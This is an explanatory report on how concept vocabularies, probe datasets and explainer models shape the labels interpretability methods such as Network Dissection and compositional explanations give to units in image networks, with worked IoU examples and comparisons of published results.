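# How concept vocabularies and explainer models shape the labels given to units in neural networks

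## How a unit gets a label, and how the available words affect it

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers in those steps, but nobody decides what each part of the network should stand for. Researchers often study a network by picking out a small part, seeing which inputs make it strongly active, and giving it a name such as "dog" or "striped texture". They do this for networks that classify photographs and for the language models behind chatbots, which can have millions of these parts.

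A unit's label has to come from some set of words. That set affects what the unit seems to represent and whether it seems to represent anything.

### Units, activations and concepts

A *unit* is the part of a network that gets a label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that turns the network's input into a single number, called the unit's *activation* on that input. The simplest unit is a neuron. In image networks, the unit is often a channel of a convolutional layer. A channel applies one small filter at every position in the picture, so it produces a map of values. Researchers either average the map into one number or compare it with the picture spot by spot.

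Much recent work instead labels the features of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which an encoder turns the activations of one layer into a list several times as long, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. The training objective rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises large entries in the list, so only a few entries are active on any one input. Each entry is a feature, and it counts as a unit because it has one activation per input. This procedure doesn't name the features, so someone still has to look at the inputs that activate each one and work out what they share. One SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label this way, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in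 Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to do this.

Single neurons are often hard to name. A unit is *monosemantic* if it responds to one coherent concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a polysemantic neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network represents a vast number of concepts as combinations of neuron activations, so each neuron helps represent many of them. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling a neuron polysemantic only if, besides responding to both concepts, interventions on its activations change the model's behaviour in connection with both. Most labels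 are based only on which inputs go with high activations.

Barez and colleagues define a "concept" as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, and they add that it need not have a natural description in human language. A network unit could therefore respond with complete consistency to one thing that no existing word names.

### Labelling as a search

To label a unit, researchers run the network under study, the *subject model*, on a *probe dataset*: a set of inputs on which they record the unit's activations. They also need a *concept vocabulary*, which is the set of words or descriptions that may serve as labels, and a measure of how closely the unit's activity follows the presence of a concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, write what remains as a search. With C for the vocabulary, c for a concept in it and δ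 for the similarity measure, the label of a unit u is

label(u) = arg max over c in C of δ(u, c)

which means the concept in C with the highest similarity to u. Some word always comes first, however badly it fits. A method can therefore add a cutoff and count the unit as interpretable only if its best score is above it.

Adding words to the list can raise a unit's best score but cannot lower it, because the original words are still available. With a fixed cutoff, the number of interpretable units can only increase or stay the same, so the same network can look more interpretable simply because the list is longer.

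The similarity measure that matters most in what follows is *intersection over union* (IoU). It needs yes-or-no data, so researchers first turn the activations into ones and zeros, typically by treating some top share of them (the top 5%, for instance) as "active" and the rest as "inactive". Let A be the set of inputs on which the unit is active and P the set of inputs in which the concept is present. Then

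IoU = |A ∩ P| / |A ∪ P|

where the bars mean "the number of items in". The top line counts the inputs where the unit is active and the concept is there. The bottom line counts the inputs where at least one of these holds. The score is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they share nothing. A word loses points for inputs that activate the unit without containing the concept, and also for inputs that contain the concept and leave the unit silent. In work on images the items are often single pixels instead of whole pictures. IoU is one choice among many, though also one of only five measures, out of 18, that passed both of the sanity tests Oikarinen and colleagues devised.

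The words in C come from three main sources. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used an annotated dictionary, a collection of images with labels that show where each listed concept appears. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used a plain word list, by default 20,000 common English words, and a model trained on pairs of images and text to score how well each word fits each image. The newest source is an *explainer model*, a language model that reads the inputs on which a unit is most active and writes a description of them. C is then whatever vocabulary the explainer model tends to use, rather than a list written in advance. Feldhus and Kopf note that the output varies a good deal with the prompt and the choice of model.

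### One unit, four vocabularies

Oikarinen and colleagues compare similarity measures using a small invented example, which can also show how the vocabulary affects a unit's label. The probe dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is a "pets" unit, active on the first three and inactive on the rest.

Two pictures show a dog, and the unit is active on both, so the intersection for "dog" is 2. Three pictures show a dog, activate the unit, or do both, so the union is 3 and the IoU is 2/3, or 0.67. "Cat" has an IoU of 1/3, or 0.33, because the unit is active on the only picture of a cat but also on two pictures without one. "Pet" has an IoU of 3/3, or 1. "Animal" has an IoU of 3/6, or 0.5, because all six pictures show an animal and the unit is active on three of them.

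These four scores are from the paper by Oikarinen and colleagues. The verdicts in the table below were calculated for this report from the same six pictures, using an illustrative cutoff of 0.6.

| Words on offer | Best label | IoU | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, pet, animal | pet | 1 | a clean detector of one concept |
| dog, cat, animal | dog | 0.67 | a "dog" unit |
| cat, animal | animal | 0.5 | uninterpretable |
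| dog, cat, with OR allowed between them | dog OR cat | 1 | a perfect match that looks polysemantic |

Nothing about the unit or the pictures differs from row to row. The cutoff matters as well: at 0.4 the third row would read 'an "animal" unit'. (Cutoffs in real work can be much lower. Bau and colleagues used 0.04, but they counted pixels across a large image collection, where overlaps are far smaller than on six hand-picked pictures.)

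### Missing, nearby, narrow and broad words

In the third row, the unit matches "pet" perfectly but is left out of the count because "pet" is not on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that their own method will give a low score to a unit that matches an ordinary human concept if the concept is not in their dictionary. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit has no clear meaning or that the dictionary lacks the right concept, and the score alone does not show which.

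The error in the second row is harder to notice because the label is close in meaning to the right one. "Dog" seems reasonable because the unit is active on every dog in the set, and only the cat picture reveals the error. Oikarinen and colleagues would call the label too specific, but they can do so because they built the example and know that the correct label is "pet", whereas nobody has that information for a unit in the middle of a real network.

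La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe a neuron in an image network that seemed, on inspection, to respond to shops and shop windows. The vocabulary, taken from an annotated collection of scenes called ADE20K, had no such entry, and the search returned "trade name, brand name" with an IoU of 0.093. They added the missing words, used a segmentation model (a model that outlines objects in pictures) to mark the new concepts, and ran the search again. The new label included the added words and had a higher IoU. They point out that this corrects the vocabulary but leaves the choice of label to the search, which would have discarded an added word that fitted worse. Still, a person had to look at the pictures and guess which words to add. The higher score shows that the new label fits better than the old one, but a word nobody tried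 might fit better still.

A unit's label can also change to a similar concept when the list of concepts stays the same. La Rosa and Gilpin compared labels based on human outlines of the ADE20K concepts with labels based on a segmentation model's outlines. For the highest range of activations, only 56% of the labels matched. One neuron got the label "cdplayer" from the human outlines and "videoplayer" from the model's, and both probably refer to the same sort of box.

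*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) tests fixed vocabularies on a larger scale. Its system starts from a set list of class names, has a language model propose further words, generates pictures of each proposal, and scores how strongly the unit responds. One neuron first labelled "pool table" responded more strongly to "weightlifting". The paper reports that the procedure finds on average 25% new concepts that predefined vocabularies miss. However, the score is the average activation on the generated pictures, with no penalty for leaving out other things that activate the unit. "Weightlifting" scores higher than "pool table" but may not cover everything the neuron responds to, and a final step in the system looks for a more general term, such as "physical exercise".

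Allowing OR, as in the fourth row, lets the vocabulary split one concept into several. "Pet" and "dog OR cat" match the same three pictures. Any measure based only on which pictures contain the concept must give them the same score, so even a perfect score can't show whether the unit responds to one thing or two. Mu and Andreas found a unit whose best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Judged by the formula alone, the unit is clearly polysemantic, but the pictures suggested that it detects vertical rails, which the vocabulary had no word for.

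The opposite happens in the first row, where a broad word covers several concepts. Somebody interested in species would say that the unit mixes two of them and that the label "pet" hides this. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a unit that responds to cats and dogs as monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species. Another neuron in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* responds to "airplane" and "airport", which count as two concepts, or as one if "aviation" is allowed as a concept. So "monosemantic" is always relative to some level of detail, and a fixed vocabulary sets that level before anyone looks at the unit.

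Even without a fixed vocabulary, the verdict on a neuron can depend on how many pictures the explainer model is shown. Dravid and colleagues used a vision-language model, GPT-5.4, with free-form answers, to judge whether neurons were monosemantic, meaning that a single visual feature explained all the pictures that most activated the neuron. The share judged monosemantic fell as the number of pictures rose from 2 to 50, and began to level off at around 20. With only two pictures, almost anything can pass for a common theme. The gap between the two groups of neurons being compared stayed about the same throughout, which suggests that such comparisons are more reliable than the absolute percentages.

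A broad word's score also depends on the probe dataset. "Animal" scores only 0.5 for the pets unit because the dataset includes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which count against it. Without those three pictures, "animal" would score 3/3, level with "pet". If only the cat were removed, "dog" would tie with "pet" at 2/2. In both cases, the search would have no further evidence for choosing between the tied words.

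## A fixed dictionary of annotated images: Network Dissection

Network Dissection labels units in image networks. It compares the places in a picture where a unit is most active with areas that people have marked and named, and labels the unit with the word whose areas fit best. Bau and colleagues wanted to measure how well a network's units line up with concepts that people recognise, so that they could compare networks. Earlier work relied on people looking at pictures and judging what each unit detects. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version, that this approach does not scale to large networks.

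### The dictionary

The words and images used in Network Dissection come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which Bau and colleagues put together from five existing collections. Broden has 63,305 images, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). Its words fall into six categories.

| Category | Average images per word | Words | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
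| object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |
| part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| color | 59,250 | 11 | a program |

Most labels apply to single pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program assigned the color labels, giving each pixel one of eleven common color names.

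The five collections used different names, so Bau and colleagues merged them until each class corresponded to one English word. They joined synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", left out 29 synonyms that were too general (such as "machine" for "car"), and kept only words with at least ten sample images. One pixel can have several labels. In their example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. A unit active only on the front legs of cats could therefore be labeled "cat" or "leg", but the merged vocabulary has no label specifically for the front legs of cats.

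The six counts in the table add up to 1,376, but the 2017 paper elsewhere gives 1,197 segmentation tasks, one per concept, and the journal version gives 1,197 as the total of these same counts. Neither paper explains the difference of 179. Most likely, some words belong to more than one category. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released includes a function that assigns each label a "primary" category, the one in which it covers the most, which would be unnecessary if every label had only one category. The code also adds a suffix to the names of scenes and colors, so they can't match labels in other categories. The repeated words should therefore be among the objects, parts, materials and textures. For example, "door" could be an object in a picture of a room and a part in a picture of a car. This inference from the code fits the numbers, and it would mean that the dictionary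 has 1,197 different entries.

### From activations to a label

Bau and colleagues run the network on every image in Broden and record each unit's activation map, the grid of values that a convolutional channel produces over a picture. This takes no training. For each unit k they then find the threshold T that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every picture:

P(activation of k > T) = 0.005

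Every unit therefore gets the same share of "active" area, about one position in 200, whether its activations are generally strong or weak.

The maps are coarser than the annotations, so the next step enlarges them. Bilinear interpolation fills in the values between neighbouring grid points, with each grid point placed at the centre of the patch of image that feeds into it. Everything in the enlarged map at or above T becomes the unit's mask, M(x), for image x. If L(x) is the set of pixels in x labelled with concept c, the score is

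IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

with both sums running over the dataset. This is not an average of separate scores for each picture. A large dog counts for more than a small one, and a picture of a dog on which the unit is silent still adds to the bottom line.

The sums for a concept include only pictures with at least one label from that concept's category. The score for "dog", for example, uses only pictures with at least one object label. A close-up of woven cloth from the texture collection may have no object labels, so it shouldn't be counted as a picture known to contain no dog.

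A unit counts as a *detector* of a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. Several concepts can pass this threshold, but only the highest-scoring one becomes the label, so some units that respond to different things are labeled with only one of them. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, a 2014 image network, that is active on horses and dogs, and another that is active on white ellipsoids and jets. The released code does save the best word in each category for every unit, so it can record a texture alongside a higher-scoring object, but it can't record both "horse" and "dog" because both are objects.

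To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count its *unique detectors*, the number of different words among its labels. This can be far smaller than the number of units that pass the cutoff. A results page from the project, MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, lists a layer in which 101 of 384 units pass but share 38 labels. Nine of those units are labeled "grass", and together they add one to the count, even if they respond to nine kinds of grass or to nine different things that tend to be green and low in the picture.

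### How high a score can get

A cutoff of 0.04 sounds very lenient, since a perfect match would score 1. But the 0.5% threshold puts a ceiling on most scores. Let q be the share of the area where the unit is active and p the share that the concept covers. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger, so

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

With q at 0.005, a concept that fills 5% of the area can score at most 0.1, even if the unit is never active on anything else. A concept that fills more than 12.5% of the area, or less than 0.02%, cannot reach the cutoff at all. (These figures are approximate. A unit is active on 0.5% of the whole dataset, but its share can be higher or lower among the pictures that have labels of a given category.)

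This method makes it hard for a unit to get a color label. Eleven color names divide up all the pixels, so the average color covers about 9% of the area, and a unit's score for it can't exceed about 0.055. A unit that responded only to grey could easily miss the cutoff for "grey". Scene labels are hard to get for a different reason, because each one covers the entire picture. If a unit recognized kitchens by the stove, and the stove took up 3% of each kitchen picture, the unit would score 0.03 for "kitchen" and miss the cutoff.

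A unit's score depends heavily on how much of Broden its word covers, and units that pass at the 0.05 cutoff may match their words about as well as the method allows. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network but keeps the networks' ranking stable, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

### What people made of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgment, using a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. AlexNet is an early image network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5). In an earlier study, three people had written short phrases for each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most. Raters first decided whether the human phrase was valid, and units without a valid phrase were excluded. For each remaining unit, raters saw 15 images with highlighted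 patches and a phrase, and answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the patches. Zhou and colleagues add that the human phrases and the automatic labels appeared in random order and were not marked as human or automatic.

| Layer | Units with a valid human phrase | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
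| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method comes within 20 points of people at conv5, near the output, but falls 45 points short at conv1, near the input. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to the dictionary, saying that Broden's color and texture words adequately describe only a minority of units there. The percentages exclude units that people could not describe, so the 71% at conv5 is a share of 194 units and leaves out the other 62.

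The journal version breaks down the ratings by type of concept, and they vary widely. At conv5, where the method does best overall, raters accepted 75% of its labels for object units but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of the phrases people wrote for texture units. Color units at conv1 show a similar gap, with 44% of the method's labels accepted and 92% of people's phrases, even though the dictionary has all the common color names. The ceiling on color scores may be part of the reason, since a color can lose to a word that fits the unit less well but covers an area closer in size to the unit's active region. Nobody seems to have tested this.

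So a label can be poor because the dictionary lacks the right word, or because another word in it scores higher. The second seems to have happened with one conv4 unit, which people described as "windows" and the method labelled "chequered". The collections behind Broden do have a word for windows ("windowpane"), so the scores determined the label. A building front with rows of windows looks a lot like a chequered pattern, and a rater looking at the top patches could accept either description. Choosing between them would require pictures that fit only one, such as a chessboard or a window with a single undivided pane.

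Another conv4 unit is closer to a case of a missing word. People called it "horizontal lines" and the method labelled it "crosswalk". The texture words, which come from the Describable Textures Dataset, include "lined" and "striped", but none of them specifies a direction, and "crosswalk" scored higher. Similarly, the dictionary has "swirly" and "spiralled" but no word for a curve that bends a particular way, so a unit tuned to curves of one orientation would be named after whatever listed object or texture happened to have such curves. These substitutes can mislead. In a network that recognises places, "crosswalk" suggests that the network has learned something about streets, while "horizontal lines" doesn't.

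Zhou and colleagues have further evidence that a unit's label can change a lot while its response to shapes and colors changes much less. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images of objects in 1,000 classes, and trained it further to recognise places. One unit began as a detector of white dogs, then was best labeled "white", then "crystalline", and finally "waterfall". Of the 117 conv5 units whose concept changed, the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and similar colors in 18, while in 13 they were similar types of object. The other 8 showed no clear pattern. The training did alter these units, so "dog" may have been right at the start. But a unit that responds to white, irregular surfaces could go from "dog" to "waterfall" without changing much, even though the two labels seem unrelated.

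### Rotating the layer

The best-known experiment in the 2017 paper tests whether single units are the right thing to label. At each position in a picture, the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 layer give 256 numbers, which form a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis for each unit. Earlier researchers had found that a random direction in such a space seemed just as meaningful as the direction of a single unit. If so, the units would not be special, since anyone could pick a random mixture of them, look at the pictures that activate it most and find a concept. Alternatively, training might line concepts up with the units themselves.

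To find out, Bau and colleagues rotated the space of unit activations. Suppose there are only two units, one active on dogs and the other on red things. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units, one equal to the sum of the old activations and the other to their difference, both divided by √2. The first new unit is active on both dogs and red things, so neither "dog" nor "red" describes it well. The rotation loses no information, because undoing it recovers the old values exactly.

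The experiment applies a random rotation Q to all 256 units at once. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, the rotated output is r = Qf(x). Replacing g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation before any further computation, so the whole network produces exactly the same outputs as before.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and partial rotations produced smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on a network trained on a larger set of places and one trained on ImageNet. The count fell in both, but it fell more in the places network, which had started with more unique detectors. To check that later layers can learn from rotated input, they retrained those layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

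The result seems solid as a comparison, in that the trained units match Broden's concepts much better than random mixtures of those units do. Both were scored with the same dictionary, pictures and cutoff, so any word missing from Broden is missing for both. Missing words could explain the 80% drop only if they fit the random mixtures far better than the original units. There is no obvious reason why they would, since a random rotation has no connection with any vocabulary. A dictionary that allows OR between words, as Mu and Andreas's does, could give the "dog or red" unit a good score, but a mixture of 256 units is unlikely to reduce to two words.

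The rotation experiment is weaker evidence about carefully chosen combinations of units. Bau and colleagues note that a concept often lines up with a combination of several units, and a well-chosen combination might match a concept better than any single unit does. Zhou and colleagues also found rotated units whose top patches looked very consistent, showing heads for example, but whose IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit. Someone who looked only at the top patches would have seen little difference between the rotated and original units.

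### Comparing networks

Bau and colleagues ranked networks by their number of unique detectors, mostly in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and deeper architectures generally had more. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet second. Networks trained to recognise places had more unique detectors than networks trained to classify the objects in ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene contains many objects, so object detectors help a network recognise it.

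This last comparison is less secure than the rotation experiment because the dictionary may favour networks trained on places. ADE, a collection of scenes, is Broden's only source of scene words and one of its two sources of object words. A network trained on places would plausibly develop units for the kinds of things that ADE's annotators outlined, whereas one trained on ImageNet may need finer distinctions that the merged vocabulary does not make.

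The additional training experiments hint at this. When Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on places and trained it further on ImageNet, several units turned into dog detectors, which they attributed to the mix of classes in ImageNet. The number of unique object detectors slowly fell during the same training. Units that are all labelled "dog" count as one unique detector, even if each responds to a different kind of dog. If the dictionary had included breed names, the count might have stayed level or risen. This doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, and the explanation about scenes and objects is plausible, but the ranking doesn't separate how cleanly the units divide up the world from how closely their divisions follow Broden's.

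The networks that learned without human labels raise the same doubt. Bau and colleagues tested AlexNet-style networks that had learned by solving jigsaw puzzles of images, adding color to grey pictures, predicting sound from video frames and so on. Most had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and the paper concludes that such training is much weaker at producing interpretable concepts. A network that solves jigsaws, though, might well have units for how the edges of two pieces fit together, and Broden has no word for that. The result for the colorization network is easier to trust. It had almost no color detectors, and the dictionary does have color words, so their absence means something. (The network saw only grey images in training.)

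Tripling the number of conv5 units in AlexNet from 256 to 768 produced many more unique detectors, but going on to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. Bau and colleagues suggest two explanations, a limit on what AlexNet can separate and a limit on how many distinct concepts help in recognising scenes. The dictionary may also be responsible, because the extra units could have become more specific than its labels. For example, nine units that each detected a different kind of grass would count as one unique detector if they all matched the label "grass".

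Some of the comparisons don't depend much on which words are in Broden. Three copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting values had similar numbers of detectors. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the count considerably but hardly changed accuracy (50.5% with it, 50.0% without). Both comparisons use the same architecture and training pictures, so the choice of words is unlikely to favour one network. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, which would have much the same effect as the random rotations.

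### Replacing the annotated images with a model

A dictionary of annotated images marks concepts in only one set of pictures. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a segmentation model, trained on ADE20K, to mark concepts in any picture. It increases the number of concepts to 1,825 and sets the activation threshold at the top 1% instead of the top 0.5%, but keeps the cutoff of 0.04.

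The model behind this comes from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018), which also notes that Broden's classes are unbalanced, with many examples of some words and hardly any of others. This does little harm when checking whether a unit matches a word, but it makes the rare words very hard for a model to learn. Using a model to mark the images therefore tends to remove rare words from the vocabulary. The reworked version, Broden+, drops object classes that appear in fewer than 50 images or cover fewer than 50,000 pixels. According to *Concept Embedding Analysis*, it has 1,002 classes, down from 1,197.

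The 2020 method found units matching 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network trained on 365 kinds of place. It labelled unit 150 "airplane", with an IoU of 0.09. Nothing in the network's training was labelled "airplane", but some of the scene classes were airfields, hangars and runways, so the unit might have been responding to tarmac. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, whose pictures had not been used to label it. A cutoff on the unit's highest activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. This is good evidence that a unit with an IoU of 0.09 can be a real detector.

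They also removed units to see what the network lost. Setting the four units most important for "ski resort" to zero lowered the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed. The first four units were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. In general, units that mattered to many classes had higher IoU scores than units that mattered to one class or none. The vocabulary may contribute to this difference, because a unit that helps with only one kind of scene could respond to something too specific for any general word. Its low score would then reflect a limit of the word list.

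Because the segmentation model can mark concepts in any picture, the 2020 method also works on networks that generate images, which no fixed collection of annotated photographs could cover. In the fifth layer of a network that generated pictures of kitchens, 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects. The vocabulary is still fixed, however, and the segmentation model adds its own errors, which can change labels, as La Rosa and Gilpin found with a different segmentation model.

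### The same units with different pictures

Changing a dictionary made of annotated images also changes the images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much this affects labels. They ran Network Dissection twice on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, first with the ADE20K part of Broden (19,733 images) and then with the Pascal part (10,103 images). For 123 neurons, the best label in each run passed the 0.04 cutoff. Six of these neurons show the range of results.

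| Neuron | Best label with ADE20K | IoU | Best label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 438 | plane | 0.045 | airplane | 0.235 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | tv monitor | 0.086 |

The first three neurons keep the same or nearly the same concept, and the last three change completely. The paper's main text gives 60 as the number of neurons, out of 123, that change completely, but the supplement gives 69 and lists 69 neurons. The higher number, 56% of the neurons, is probably right. The authors decided which labels count as "very different", and a few cases are debatable, such as "water" and "boat" or "car" and "bus".

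Even when the concept stays the same, the score can change a great deal between datasets. Neuron 438 scores 0.045 for "plane" with ADE20K, which barely qualifies it as a detector, and 0.235 for "airplane" with Pascal, which makes it look like one of the best in the layer. Bau and colleagues call the IoU a confidence score that is comparable across networks. That may be true when the images are the same, but scores from different datasets can't be compared.

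Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the labels changed because the neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 239, for example, might respond to both pool tables and horses, with each dataset bringing out one of the two. They scored both labels on both datasets. If a neuron responded to both concepts, both labels should pass the cutoff on at least one dataset. Only 7 of the 69 neurons met this criterion, and the paper concludes that polysemantic neurons are not the reason for the changed labels.

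The check is a little weaker than it looks, because the datasets use different words for the same things. For 18 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane" or "train", and the ADE20K score for that label is always 0.0. But ADE20K calls these things "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", so the zeros may only mean that the code found nothing under the Pascal name. Neuron 47, for example, is labeled "pool table" with ADE20K, at 0.135, and "airplane" with Pascal. Its ADE20K score for "plane" is not listed. That score was at most 0.135, since "pool table" had the highest score, but it could still have been well above the cutoff. The mismatch affects about a quarter of the neurons, though, and neuron 239 is not one of them. It scored 0.011 for "horse" with ADE20K and 0.0 for "pool table" with Pascal.

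Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the real cause is the difference between the images in Pascal and ADE20K. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

Network Dissection's threshold would make such differences matter more, because it always counts the top 0.5% of activations on the given pictures as "active". Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to horses, and horses fill 0.01% of the area in some dataset. The active area is fifty times larger than that, so nearly all of it must be other things. By the ceiling worked out earlier, even a perfect horse detector could score no more than 0.02 for "horse" on those pictures, and it would be labeled with whichever other concept scored highest. With more horses in the pictures, the same neuron would be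 labeled "horse". It is only a guess that this happened to neuron 239, but the example shows how a label can change without the neuron having two meanings in any interesting sense.

The choice of dataset also affects other explanation methods. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the network's predictions by finding the combination of concepts that best reproduced them. For "hockey arena", the concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. They also tested TCAV, which finds a direction in the network's activations for each concept. For 32 concepts that were common enough in both datasets, they compared the direction learned from ADE20K with the one learned from Pascal. The average cosine similarity was below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, even though both directions were good at recognising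 the concept.

They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the pictures the network was trained on. To check the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the network's last layer on the probe dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained network agreed with the original 75.7% of the time with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. By this measure, ADE20K is the better choice for a network trained on places, though still not a close match. However, few datasets have concept labels, so researchers often have no good alternative to Broden.

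### Words that are hard to learn, and too many of them

Ramaswamy and colleagues raise two more problems with using Broden's words in explanations. One is that many of the concepts are harder to recognise than the things they are supposed to explain. They trained a simple classifier for each Broden concept, using image features from a network trained on ImageNet. They scored each classifier by normalized average precision, which measures how well it ranks pictures with the concept above pictures without it, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the 365 kinds of place. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the concepts that one method used to explain it scored lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%. It seems unlikely that a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising screen doors,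 which are much harder to recognise.

For unit labels, this would be a reason to doubt any label that names a hard concept, since the unit may be responding to something simpler that tends to appear with it. But some Broden concepts have little more than ten positive examples, and a classifier may fail after ten examples only because ten is too few. The test also used features of the whole image, in which a small object can get lost, while a convolutional unit responds to one region at a time. A low score by itself therefore doesn't show that a label is wrong.

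The other problem is that people can handle only so many concepts. In a study with 125 online participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed pictures with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and asked which concepts were present and which of four scenes the network would predict. With 8 concepts, participants found 71.7% of those in the picture and took a median of 17.4 seconds per picture. With 32, they found 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. The longer lists did not help them predict the network's answer. Accuracy was between 63% and 65% for all three lengths, barely better than the 60.0% that people achieved from example pictures with no concepts. When participants could choose the number of concepts in an explanation, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64.

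The paper derives from this an upper limit of 32 concepts, which it contrasts with the 1,197 in Broden. But the limit applies to how many concepts a person has to deal with in one explanation, and Network Dissection gives each unit a single word, however long the dictionary is. A person can use the label "windowpane" without reading the other 1,196 entries. The limit starts to matter when an explanation of one prediction draws on many labelled units, or when the label of a single unit grows into a long formula.

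## Combining words with AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection gives each unit a single word, even if the unit responds to several things. Mu and Andreas extended the method by allowing labels to be logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their *compositional explanations* need no new annotations because the formulas combine words already in Broden.

### Searching for a formula

A formula is any word in the dictionary or any combination of formulas made with AND, OR and NOT. Each formula picks out an area in every picture. "Water OR river" covers all pixels with either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones. The rest works as in Network Dissection, and the label is the formula whose area has the highest IoU with the unit's active area.

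Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. They used ADE20K pictures and 1,105 Broden words for scenes, objects, parts and colors. There are about 12 billion formulas with just three different words (counting different orders separately), which is too many to check, so they used a beam search. It starts from the ten best single words and attaches every other word to each of them with OR, AND or AND NOT, which gives about 33,000 two-word formulas. It keeps the ten that score best, attaches a third word to those, and so on. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one word to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little.

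A beam search can miss the best formula because it drops low-scoring pairs of words before trying a third word with them. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that always finds the best formula up to a set length, which was three words in their tests. It calculates the highest score each unfinished formula could reach and drops the formula if another is certain to do better. A beam search of size 5 returned a different formula from this search for 9% of the units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The differences in score were small; in the ResNet, the affected units averaged 0.073 with the beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search.

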